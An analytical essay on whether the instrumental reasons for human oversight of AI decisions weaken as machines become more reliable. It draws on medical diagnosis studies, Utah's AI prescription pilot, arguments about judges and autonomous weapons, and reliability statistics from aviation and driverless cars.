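# Whether instrumental reasons for human involvement fade as AI becomes more reliable

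## Why people are kept involved in decisions machines could make

Human involvement means having a person make, approve, check or stand ready to take over a decision or task that a machine could perform. Hospitals, airlines, courts and armies all do this, and some laws require it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of AI systems in high-risk uses. Much of the case for human involvement seems to be based on the faults of machines, and AI systems have improved a great deal within a few years. It is an open question whether the case becomes weaker as those faults are reduced.

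*Superhuman performance of a large language model* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) on 79 cases from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The model and the doctors each listed likely diagnoses at three points: on arrival, after the emergency doctor had seen the patient, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other attending physicians graded the lists blind, and more than four times in five they could not tell whether a list came from the model or a doctor. On arrival, when a doctor knows least, the model's list included the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 65.8% of cases, against 54.4% and 48.1% for the two doctors. By admission the gap had narrowed, with the model at 79.7% and the doctors at 75.9% and 68.4%. The later version in the journal *Science* covers 76 patients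 and puts the model at 67%, according to Medical Brief. Far stronger models have since replaced o1. But diagnosis from a written record is only part of emergency care, and the 2024 paper notes that decisions there are often about who is seen first, where the patient goes next and what to do immediately.

Suppose a hospital installs such a system and requires a doctor to approve every diagnosis before anyone acts on it. On average, the doctor diagnoses less accurately than the system. What purpose does the doctor's approval serve?

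*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a randomised study of a similar arrangement in simulated text consultations. A version of AMIE, Google's diagnostic system, interviewed patients but had to leave all individual advice for a primary care doctor to authorise. The overseeing doctors strongly preferred its consultations to those conducted under the same restriction by nurse practitioners, physician assistants and other primary care doctors. The study required the overseeing doctors' authorisation regardless of how they rated the consultations.

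A hospital may have several reasons to keep a doctor involved in decisions a machine could make. The doctor may notice the one patient in a hundred whom the system gets badly wrong. Somebody has to be able to carry on if the network goes down. The family may want to know who decided, and a court may want someone to answer for the decision. These reasons are instrumental because they depend on the results of involving people. Somebody may also hold that a hospital owes a frightened patient the judgment of another human being. This reason is intrinsic because it would remain even if the results were no better, or somewhat worse.

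Suppose the hospital dropped the approval for a year, and deaths, complaints, lawsuits and patients' trust all stayed the same. Someone with only instrumental reasons would leave the approval off and give the doctors their time back, while someone with an intrinsic reason would want to restore it. An intrinsic reason need not be absolute, which is why the definition includes "somewhat worse". A person might accept a handful of missed diagnoses a year for the sake of a human decision, but not a hundred.

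Writers often mix the two sorts of reason. Susienka, writing in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, argues that recognition respect, which people owe one another simply as persons, "requires that someone bear the moral weight" of decisions like a life sentence or a refusal to cover life-saving treatment. That is an intrinsic reason or close to one, yet Susienka adds that part of the worry is about having an identifiable agent to hold accountable for mistakes. This second reason is instrumental, because it values human involvement for the accountability that results. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in the abstract of a 2024 lecture for the Global Priorities Institute, called human agency "a fundamental value" and also linked the threats to it with growing gaps in income, status and political voice.

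Patients' reasons for wanting a human doctor are just as hard to classify as instrumental or intrinsic. Adam Rodman, a senior author of the emergency-room study, told *The Guardian* that patients "want humans to guide them through life or death decisions", as Angelo (2026) reports in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*. They may want this because they expect a doctor to catch mistakes, in which case the wish could fade as AI becomes more reliable, or they may want it whatever the error rate. Either way, a hospital manager has an instrumental reason to respect the wish, because doing so helps satisfy patients, even if the patients' own reason is intrinsic.

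A person who sees no value in human agency itself can still strongly want a doctor to sign off on an AI system's decisions. As long as doctors catch enough of the system's errors, or patients refuse to come without a doctor involved, this person will often support the same hospital policy as someone who thinks human decisions matter in their own right, so a policy recommendation alone doesn't show which view someone holds.

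### Forms of involvement

Researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met at Dagstuhl, Germany, in 2025 to define human oversight of AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting working definition, a "deliberate human activity" that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and its outputs, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law call for it. Because the activity is deliberate, an organisation has to assign the role and train people for it, so a bystander who happens to notice something doesn't count. Several people may share the work. With a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, for example, a radiologist corrects the report on one patient, a safety officer watches for a slow decline in the tool's accuracy, and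 a compliance officer can order the developers to retrain it.

On this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms rarer and less severe, so the concept is purely instrumental. A doctor whose approval comforts the patient but prevents no harm is not overseeing the system effectively. Human involvement is a broader term that also covers people whose presence serves a purpose other than safety.

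Involvement comes in at least five forms.

| Form | What the person does | In the emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Makes the decision, perhaps with the machine's advice | The doctor diagnoses and may look at the system's list |
| Approving each case | Accepts, changes or rejects every output before it takes effect | The doctor signs off each diagnosis |
| Monitoring | Watches the system run and steps in at signs of trouble | A senior doctor follows the diagnoses on a screen |
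| Standing ready to take over | Leaves the routine work to the machine and takes over when it stops or fails | Doctors diagnose when the system is down |
| Setting the goals | Determines what the system is for and which errors matter most | The hospital board decides how many false alarms to accept for each stroke the system finds |

The common phrases match this only roughly. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes a human as "in the loop" when they take an active part while the system runs, "on the loop" when they supervise and intervene only when necessary, and "out of the loop" when the system runs without direct intervention. People who determine the system's overall functioning are "in command". Industry usage is looser. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, found the phrase applied to people who give an assistant its instructions,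 people who take over from an agent at key moments such as a payment, and people who review finished work.

Chiodo and colleagues also offer a stricter test, taken from computability theory. They treat the human as an "oracle", an outside source that a program can consult during a computation. A consultation counts as a real query only if the answer can change which outputs are possible, and the power to halt the machine is not enough. If there are no real queries, the person does "trivial monitoring". If there is exactly one, at the end, and its answer becomes the output, the person performs an "endpoint action". If there is more than one, there is "involved interaction". In their example of a route planner, a driver who can only take or refuse a single proposed route is monitoring trivially, one who picks from several routes performs an endpoint action, and one who helps shape the journey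 from the choice of destination onwards is involved. By this test, even a senior doctor who can block a diagnosis but not amend it is a trivial monitor, though the word "approval" covers both that doctor and one who can rewrite the diagnosis.

Since January 2026, Utah has let a company, Doctronic, test an AI system that renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, with a plan to reduce doctors' review in three phases. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) describes the phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, which one of Doctronic's founders described to Fierce Healthcare as having "doctors in the loop, but the AI is still doing all the work". In the second, a doctor reviews renewals soon after the system issues them, and in the third, doctors review only random samples. The system moves to the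 next phase only after it has been shown to be safe in the current one. The thresholds are 250 requests in each group of medicines for prior review and the next 1,000 for later review, according to *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026). In July, doctors were still reviewing all the orders and the company expected to move to full automation soon, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026).

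Utah officials have drafted a law that would define what a doctor's review must consist of. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft of 24 November treats review as meaningful only if a licensed clinician evaluates "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient and has authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample, checking afterwards, or merely confirming that the software has run or the paperwork is in order does not count. Nor does giving the clinician a veto over outputs that otherwise take effect by default, or leaving the review to someone with too many cases, too little time or too little information. Phase three of the pilot keeps only random sampling as routine review, which would not meet this standard.

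### Error correction, fallback and legitimacy

Arguments about whether people should stay involved rely mostly on three instrumental reasons, although there are longer lists of roles for a human in the loop.

The most familiar reason is error correction, in which a person checks each of the machine's outputs and corrects any mistakes. This helps only if the machine makes errors that the person can recognise and the person doesn't spoil too many correct outputs. The American College of Physicians (ACP) relied on this reason in a joint letter to the chair of Utah's medical licensing board. It objected to letting AI approve prescription renewals independently because a refill request can be the moment when a doctor notices that a patient is getting worse. Doctronic reports that its system and doctors agree in 97% of cases, and in the other 3% either side may have been right. Early in the pilot,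 the company graded its reported disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

Some hope that people will do more than correct a machine's errors. The "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics holds that a person and a computer together outperform either alone. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy and treat it as the most demanding kind of effective oversight. BMJ's *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites recent studies that contradict the theorem, in which AI systems working alone outperformed doctors who had access to the same systems. Emanuel and colleagues go further in a *JAMA* article, which epocrates summarises in *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). They think AI alone will probably soon give better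 care than doctor-supervised AI on five cognitive tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing. Two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care.

A fallback is a person who takes over decisions only when the machine stops or fails. Gaube and colleagues call this a handover, and list power cuts among the causes of a complete breakdown. The person must have kept the skill and be able to grasp the situation quickly enough to use it. Unlike a checker, who is there to catch output that looks fine but is wrong, a fallback is needed when there is no output at all or when the system has reached the limit of what it can handle. The Utah pilot includes a version of this, because the system must pass complex or conflicting cases to a doctor.

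A decision is legitimate when the people subject to it have good grounds to accept it as rightful, even if it goes against them. A human decision-maker might supply those grounds by listening, by giving reasons, or by being someone a court can hold to account. In medicine, Rodman observed that no formal framework for accountability exists for AI diagnoses. The Utah draft would create something like one. If a system acts before a clinician reviews its output, whoever controls the system would count as a health care provider, and patients could sue that party for malpractice. Legitimacy is less clearly an instrumental reason than error correction is, because many people care about rightful decisions for their own sake. But involving a person is still a means to legitimacy, so if something else could make the decision equally legitimate, this reason for involving the person would be gone.

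### What happens as reliability rises

A reason for human involvement is reliability-dependent if it weakens as the machine makes fewer or milder errors. Reliability here means how rarely a system fails under the conditions it will meet, including unusual ones. This differs from average accuracy on a test. The 65.8% from Boston, for example, is an average over 79 cases, so it is of little use in predicting how the model would handle a rare poisoning.

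For each of the three reasons, then, the question is whether it weakens as reliability rises, how fast, and whether it ever reaches zero. A little notation helps to show what hangs on this. Let *r* be the machine's reliability and *B*(*r*) the total benefit that a person's involvement brings through error correction, fallback and legitimacy. Let *c* be its cost, which includes the person's time, the delay, and any correct outputs that the person replaces with wrong ones. Someone with only instrumental reasons keeps the person involved as long as

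*B*(*r*) > *c*.

Someone who also values human agency for itself adds an amount *a* that does not depend on reliability, and keeps the person involved as long as

*B*(*r*) + *a* > *c*.

While *B*(*r*) exceeds *c*, both views favor keeping a person involved, and the size of *a* makes no difference. They disagree once *B*(*r*) has dropped below *c* but *B*(*r*) + *a* has not. Real reasons do not add up this neatly, and nobody has a common unit for missed diagnoses and human dignity. Still, the inequalities show that the instrumental case can fail well before *B*(*r*) reaches zero, and that if *B*(*r*) levels off above *c*, the two views can go on agreeing however reliable the machines become.

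Some policies already make human review depend on how well the AI performs. Utah's phases reduce the doctor's review as evidence of safety comes in. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model state law written by the Cicero Institute, an American policy group. Under it, a company could earn a full licence to treat patients by AI, without human supervision of each case, once its system performs at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa. Axios observed that keeping humans in the loop assumes that people decide better than AI, and suggested that today's promise to do so may turn out to be temporary.

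Whether instrumental reasons for human involvement fade determines how long people who disagree about the value of agency can keep supporting the same rules, and it affects how they should write those rules now. Someone who cares only about results has reason to want the rule to include a test for when the human check may end, as in Utah. Someone who values human decisions for their own sake, or who fears gradual disempowerment (a slow loss of human influence as institutions come to need people less), has reason to resist such a test, or at least to ask what will protect human involvement once a system passes it. That person also takes a risk by arguing in public only from machine error, because the argument will persuade fewer people as errors become rare.

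## Which reasons depend on machines making mistakes

We can test whether a reason for human involvement is reliability-dependent by imagining a machine that never errs, and that everyone knows never errs, and seeing how much of the reason remains. If the reason disappears, it depended entirely on the machine's mistakes, and if it is as strong as before, it never depended on them.

If an emergency department's diagnostic system is never wrong, a doctor who has to approve every diagnosis has no mistakes to catch. Any diagnosis the doctor changes is a false override, in which a wrong output replaces a correct one, so the approval can only add errors. But a patient may still want a person to explain why she can't go home.

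A machine that "never errs" must never break down or give a wrong answer. The test doesn't address how anyone could know that a machine was flawless, which is a separate hard problem. It also shows only whether a reason would remain if machines were perfect, not how quickly the reason would weaken as they improved. Nobody would need to check a nuclear plant's control system if it were perfect, but the case for checking might still be strong if it failed once in a million hours.

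### Judges who could stand trial

The usual argument for keeping people involved is that they catch errors machines miss. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson find this argument plausible for now but expect that it "will wear thin as technology evolves". They therefore look for a defence of human judges and jurors that doesn't depend on machines making mistakes.

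1. In a democracy, citizens govern themselves as equals.
2. When one citizen passes judgment on another, they remain equals only if they could have changed places, so that whoever judges could also be judged. This is what Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call role-reversibility.
3. A machine cannot stand trial or go to prison, so it cannot change places with a defendant.
4. A machine's verdict therefore lacks something that a human verdict has, even if both are correct.

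Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. Jurors come from the same public as defendants, and someone who votes to convict this year could be on trial the next. They don't think jury trials arose because of this, at least not in any strong sense, but they count it among the best reasons for keeping jury trials.

None of the four steps involves accuracy, so the argument seems to pass the test. Whether it does depends on why the second step is true. If it is true because people who could be judged themselves take more care over the evidence, then role-reversibility is a way of getting better verdicts, and it is unnecessary once a machine gives perfect ones. The argument passes only if being judged by an equal matters in itself, which is how Brennan-Marquez and Henderson mean it.

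They concede that a large enough gain in accuracy might outweigh role-reversibility. They also say a legal system will be ready for robot judges and jurors when it has robot defendants. So their objection to machine judges is that the law cannot put a machine on trial, however well it judges.

One objection is that human judges and defendants rarely change places. A judge on a secure salary is unlikely ever to be charged with benefit fraud. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that the same law still applies to the judge, but that equality is rather formal. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, draws the opposite conclusion from the ideals of law. He argues that the values behind the rule of law require people to automate it, and he defends leaving even the formulation of law to machines. If equality before the law means treating like cases alike,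 a flawless machine would provide more of it than any jury could.

### Weapons that never hit the wrong person

Philosophers disagree in much the same way about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Many objections to these weapons are contingent, meaning that they hold only while the weapons have certain faults. A weapon that mistakes a farmer for a rifleman is objectionable, but a better one might not make that mistake. The worry about a "responsibility gap" is also contingent, because the gap arises when a weapon kills a civilian by mistake and neither the commander nor the programmers can fairly take the blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* points out that nobody would have to worry about robot mistakes if robots never made them.

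In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) offer two objections that are meant not to be contingent. The first is that no list of rules can capture moral judgment, which takes abilities that machines cannot have, such as moral imagination. But if the lack of these abilities shows up as bad decisions, the objection doesn't apply to a machine that is assumed to make none. It also fits current AI models less well, since they learn from examples rather than follow a list of written rules.

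In their second objection, Purves and colleagues grant that a weapon might choose exactly the targets that an ideal soldier would choose. They argue that killing someone in war is fully right only if whoever does it acts for the right reasons, an idea with roots in the just war tradition and its requirement of right intention. On one leading account, acting for a reason means having something like a belief about what counts in favour of the act, and on another it means finding a consideration striking when thinking about the act. Purves and colleagues hold that AI can do neither and so cannot act for reasons at all. They conclude that every killing by such a weapon is deficient in one respect, even if the target was legitimate.

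Purves and colleagues support this by comparing an autonomous weapon to a soldier who obeys every rule of war but is a sociopath, unmoved by moral considerations. Most people would rather not have this soldier in the army, even if he never shoots the wrong person. Some sociopaths will get through military screening, but Purves and colleagues think it would be much worse for a state to deploy large numbers of them as a matter of policy. They regard the mass use of autonomous weapons as such a policy.

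Both premises are open to dispute. Many philosophers think an act can be permissible whatever its motive, as when a doctor saves a patient only for the fee. Purves and colleagues, writing in 2015, had narrow systems in mind, which they described as unable even to diagnose an illness from a list of symptoms. AI models now do this better than many doctors, and they write out reasons for their conclusions. That doesn't prove they act for those reasons, but it is now less obvious that they can't.

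Purves and colleagues call their objection to autonomous weapons a pro tanto reason, one that always counts for something but that other reasons can outweigh. They do not claim that it justifies an absolute ban, and they accept that it might be outweighed if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. Their example is a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. Unlike an ordinary mine, it chooses whom to kill, and it does so without the right reasons, which counts against it. But it spares civilians whom the ordinary mine would kill, and they think it would be a moral improvement in that respect.

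Greater reliability can thus defeat a reason for human involvement in two ways. It can make the reason disappear, as happens to error correction when there are no errors. Or it can leave the reason intact and raise the price of acting on it. The earlier inequality, *B*(*r*) + *a* > *c*, treated the cost of involving a person as fixed. But a better machine produces more correct outputs for the person to spoil, so it is more accurate to write *c*(*r*). Human involvement then loses once

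*c*(*r*) > *B*(*r*) + *a*,

even though *a* is as large as it ever was.

Suppose that in a thousand strikes soldiers would kill forty civilians by mistake and an autonomous weapon would kill four. Anyone who still wants soldiers to decide has to say that acting for the right reasons is worth thirty-six lives, and few people would. But an outweighed reason still has some force. Someone who misses a friend's wedding to take an accident victim to hospital has done the right thing and still owes the friend an apology. Similarly, if soldiers became as accurate as the weapon, an army that had replaced them only because of the extra deaths would have reason to let them decide again, while an army that had only ever cared about errors would not.

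Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, doubts that there is any moral reason for human involvement in targeting that doesn't depend on how reliable the system is. In one case, an operator targets a man who is approaching a friendly base in enemy uniform with a rocket launcher. In another, the operator has a defence system attack anyone who meets the same description, on equally good data. Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between the two. She would keep a person confirming each target if that makes the system work better, but she is not persuaded that any moral reason to do so remains if the system works as well or better without one.

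Some defenders of autonomous weapons rely on arguments other than death counts. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that just war theory permits these weapons and that responsibility is not the crucial question. Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, argues that the case for letting machines select targets, at least in some restricted settings, is stronger than critics have usually admitted, but that there is still something ethically wrong with it.

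In November 2026, 128 states agreed to start drafting an international instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). They left open whether any new rules will be binding, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

### Nine roles for a person in the loop

Lawmakers require human involvement in many places besides the special cases of courts and battlefields. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that a lawmaker might want the human involved to play. They take no side on whether machines should make important decisions, and they include some roles they find distasteful. One person often plays several roles. The flawless-machine test gives different results for different roles.

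| Role | What the person is there to do | What remains if the machine never errs | Depends on reliability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Put right outputs that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case | Nothing, if bias and poor fit count as errors | Yes |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it malfunctions | Nothing, if breakdowns count as errors | Yes |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that the affected person can accept or contest | The wish to know why, but little to contest | Partly |
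| Dignitary | Make sure that the affected person is more than an object or a data point | Everything, if a human decision shows respect in itself; less, if the person is there to hear objections or adjust for circumstances | Partly |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision, legally or morally | Answering for correct decisions that hurt someone | Partly |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation | Only the symbol of human control | Partly |
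| Friction | Slow the system down, or slow its adoption | Harm that comes from speed and efficiency | No |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | Everything | No |
| Interface | Help people to use the system | Everything, until people can use it without help | No |

Most people think first of the corrective role. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and seize their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. When a person also reviewed the case, the error rate was much lower but still 44%. If MIDAS had made no mistakes, the reviewer would have had nothing to correct.

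But some of the human role in correcting errors depends on what counts as an error. Crootof and colleagues describe a system that calculates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion if necessary. This is reasonable for most patients but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A machine that never errs would have to account for that refusal. It is harder to say whether bias is an error. A system might predict perfectly who will default on a loan and still turn people down because of disadvantages that past discrimination created. Somebody has to decide whether that is an error before anyone can build a machine that avoids it, so people would still have to set the goals of a flawless machine.

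Only part of the justificatory role depends on machines making mistakes. One purpose of giving reasons is to let people challenge mistaken decisions, and with no mistakes there is little to challenge. But a prisoner may want to know why the parole board refused release even if the refusal was correct. Accuracy doesn't satisfy this wish, but a good explanation from a machine might.

Crootof and colleagues distinguish strong and weak versions of the dignitary role. In the strong version, a decision shows respect because a human makes it. In the weak version, the person matters because of what they do, such as listening to the defendant's side or noticing unusual circumstances. The weak version depends on how reliable the AI is to the extent that these activities exist to prevent mistakes.

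Susienka defends something close to the strong version, arguing that somebody must bear the moral weight of a life-altering decision even if an AI system always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Doctors and judges have duties to particular patients and defendants, and Susienka thinks they do not fulfil those duties by reporting a machine's conclusion, even if it is right. Susienka also thinks that a machine that treated every defendant the same would not be treating them as equals, because it would not recognise any of them. A human signature on the machine's decision may not be enough either, because people under pressure to conform would seldom override it. A rule that only adds an approval step might therefore satisfy neither people who want fewer errors nor people who want recognition.

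Much of the accountability role disappears once machines stop making errors, because there are no wrongful accusations or negligent deaths for anyone to answer for. Organisations sometimes keep a person in the loop mainly to take the blame, without giving them any power over the outcome. Crootof and colleagues call this person a "liability sponge", and there would be no blame to take if the machine never failed. Purves and colleagues also identified a "merit gap", the positive counterpart of the responsibility gap, in which there is nobody to praise when a machine does well, but they found it much less worrying.

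The roles at the bottom of the table matter most for whether instrumental reasons fade, because they are instrumental but don't depend on machine error. A law that requires a driver in every automated lorry might exist to protect drivers' jobs. That reason becomes more urgent as the lorries improve, because employers then have more to gain from dismissing the drivers. The case for friction can also grow stronger as machines improve. A face recognition system that never misidentifies anyone is a more powerful surveillance tool than one that often does, so people who worry about privacy have more reason to want a slow human step.

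These reasons are easy to mistake for ones that depend on reliability, because people often present them that way. Crootof and colleagues observe that professionals who want to keep their jobs can easily argue that they must stay to correct errors. While machines make many errors, protecting jobs and correcting errors both support keeping a human involved, so nobody has to say which aim they have in mind. Crootof and colleagues want the aim of protecting jobs to be explicit, partly because someone who cares about errors might do better to demand a more accurate machine. Protecting a doctor's job is hard to justify if the doctor injures more patients than the machine would.

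### Choices with no best answer

The flawless-machine test assumes that there is a right answer for the machine to find, but sometimes there may not be one. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Chang describes hard choices as those between two comparable options where neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang calls such options "on a par". Examples include whether to become a doctor or an architect, and whether to live in the city or the country.

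The usual argument that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another uses a small improvement. Let *A* be a career in medicine and *B* a career in architecture, and suppose that neither seems better than the other. Let *A*⁺ be the same medical career with a slightly higher salary, which makes it better than *A*. If *A* and *B* were exactly equal, *A*⁺ would also have to be better than *B*. But a few hundred dollars a year doesn't seem to settle whether someone should be a doctor or an architect, so *A* and *B* are not equal.

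Chang distinguishes hard choices from cases of uncertainty, vagueness or options that can't be compared. As far as the options themselves are concerned, flipping a coin is permissible in those cases but not in a hard choice. On Chang's wider theory, a person settles a hard choice by committing to one option, which gives them a new reason to choose it. A machine could know everything about medicine and architecture without finding that reason, because that reason doesn't exist until the person commits.

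If this is right, making machines more reliable does not remove the reason to involve a person in a hard choice, because there is no better answer for the machine to miss. Chang thinks that machines that decide for people are already common and that trying to ban them is unrealistic, so designers should instead build machines that recognise hard choices and involve a person in them. Recognising hard choices depends on reliability, so a better machine would consult people less often but with better reason.

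Some philosophers deny that options can be on a par and think they only seem to be because words like "better" are vague. If so, a coin toss could settle the choice. Even if the argument is right, it supports involving a particular person, not just any human. If an elderly patient has to choose between a risky operation and some months of comfortable care, the commitment that matters is the patient's, and neither the doctor nor the machine should make it. And many of the decisions that people now check, such as whether a patient has had a stroke, are not hard choices in this sense because they have a correct answer.

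### Contingent reasons that last, and reasons that depend on something else

A reason for human involvement that would disappear if machines were flawless may still last a very long time. People have bought home insurance for centuries because houses can burn down, which is also a contingent fact. Similarly, a hospital may have good grounds to check its diagnostic system for as long as the system makes some errors that doctors can catch at a reasonable cost. A reason that would survive any gain in accuracy, however, may be so weak that a small saving in money or lives immediately outweighs it.

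A reason that survives the test isn't necessarily permanent, since it may depend on some other fact that can change. The need for someone to explain decisions depends on how well machines can explain their own, and the need to protect jobs depends on what other work is available. Role-reversibility depends on who can stand trial. The objection about acting for the right reasons depends on what goes on in a machine when it decides. Susienka's objection partly depends on this too, because it assumes that AI lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability, though Susienka adds that even a machine capable of bearing moral weight would not have the obligations that people have to one another. Machines could become flawless without any of these facts changing. The facts could also change while accuracy stays the same, for example if a parliament made machines liable to prosecution.

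## What it takes to know that a machine is reliable

A hospital deciding whether to stop requiring a doctor's approval can judge its diagnostic system's reliability only from its performance so far. That record may be a poor guide to the rare cases for which the hospital kept the doctor. So even someone who wants people involved only because machines make mistakes has to decide how much evidence of reliability is enough.

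### Four meanings of "more reliable"

People call a machine more reliable when its average accuracy goes up, when its severe failures become rarer, when it copes better with changed conditions, or when there is better evidence of how rarely it fails. Any of these can happen without the others. Suppose the hospital installs a new version of its system, with these results:

| Per 10,000 patients | Old version | New version |
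|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Harmless error | 990 | 490 |
| Dangerous error | 10 | 10 |

Accuracy has risen from 90% to 95%, but as many patients are in danger as before. If the doctor's approval exists to catch dangerous errors, the reason for it is just as strong. A trial on 300 patients would probably detect the gain in accuracy but include no dangerous errors. This pattern matters for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), most of their failures are benign but some are catastrophic.

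Performing steadily when conditions change is another aspect of reliability. A system that diagnoses well from one hospital's notes may do worse with notes from a hospital that uses different abbreviations. A machine can be excellent in all these respects before anyone has good reason to believe it is. Its demonstrated reliability, the level that the available evidence supports, may be far below its true reliability.

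### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a machine fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If a value of *p* would make a clean record less than 5% likely, statisticians usually rule that value out. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

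(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be one in a million, but 3,000 trials are too few to distinguish that from one in ten thousand. A single failure in *n* trials raises the upper bound from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

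In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, if none of the first 250 renewals in a group of medicines contained a harmful mistake, the rate of harmful mistakes could still be as high as 1.2%. Another 1,000 renewals without one would lower that upper limit to 0.24%. Whether that is low enough depends on how badly the mistakes harm patients.

For machines that can kill many people at once, the testing needed to demonstrate reliability becomes impractically long. Civil aviation usually requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. But by the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that a system meets it would take about three billion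 hours of operation without a failure, which is more than 300,000 years for one computer running continuously.

One shortcut engineers have tried is to predict a program's reliability from its history of bugs, since each repair should make the next failure rarer. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), tried this at NASA with data from six programs. The first version of one program failed on 98% of its inputs, and its sixth version failed on fewer than one in a thousand. They extended the trend to the level needed for flight control and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs. Testers would need about 340,000 years to come across the last one.

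Littlewood and Strigini show that another shortcut, trusting a developer with a good history, adds little. If someone starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed on all of *n* projects, they should give the next project a (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) probability of success. After ten successes out of ten, the next system still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. They conclude more generally that engineers might well build a system with ultra-high reliability, but wouldn't know they had done so until people had used it for a very long time.

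### What driverless cars have shown since

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same statistics to cars. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about twelve and a half years. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also pointed out that the better the cars become, the harder it is to measure how good they are, because there are fewer failures to count. They were more hopeful about measuring injuries and crashes, which are so common that a few million miles might be enough if the cars performed perfectly.

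By June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. They had about three of these serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

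Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. At the national rate, about three people would die in 271.3 million miles of human driving, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum.

Waymo publishes these figures itself, but it bases them on crash reports that federal rules require, and other researchers can download the data and repeat the analysis. However, the comparison leaves out freeways, and the cities it covers have no appreciable snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Remote humans can also help the cars, so the record doesn't measure the machine's driving alone.

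Waymo collected all of these miles after removing the driver. Before that, it had to rely on other evidence, such as simulations. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful, but it depends on the simulation being realistic. To show that a machine doesn't need a person to prevent the rarest and worst failures, a company may have to run it without one.

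### When the bound fails

The 3/*n* rule assumes that future trials will be like past ones. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability is always its reliability in a particular environment, and that nobody could calculate the figure for one environment from the figure for another. Nobody can predict from Waymo's record in Phoenix how its cars would handle a blizzard. Similarly, a hospital that tested its diagnostic system in summer has little evidence about how it would perform in a winter with a new virus.

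The machine can also change when it is updated. A repair may introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. Strictly, then, the count of clean trials should restart with each update. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, arguing that each release would have too few on its own. The human drivers' rate is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a new release judged only on its own driving would need about 14 million miles without one to show that it was safer. Waymo could manage that because it drives millions of miles a week, but a hospital whose supplier replaces the underlying AI model every few months might never see enough patients to test one model before the next arrives.

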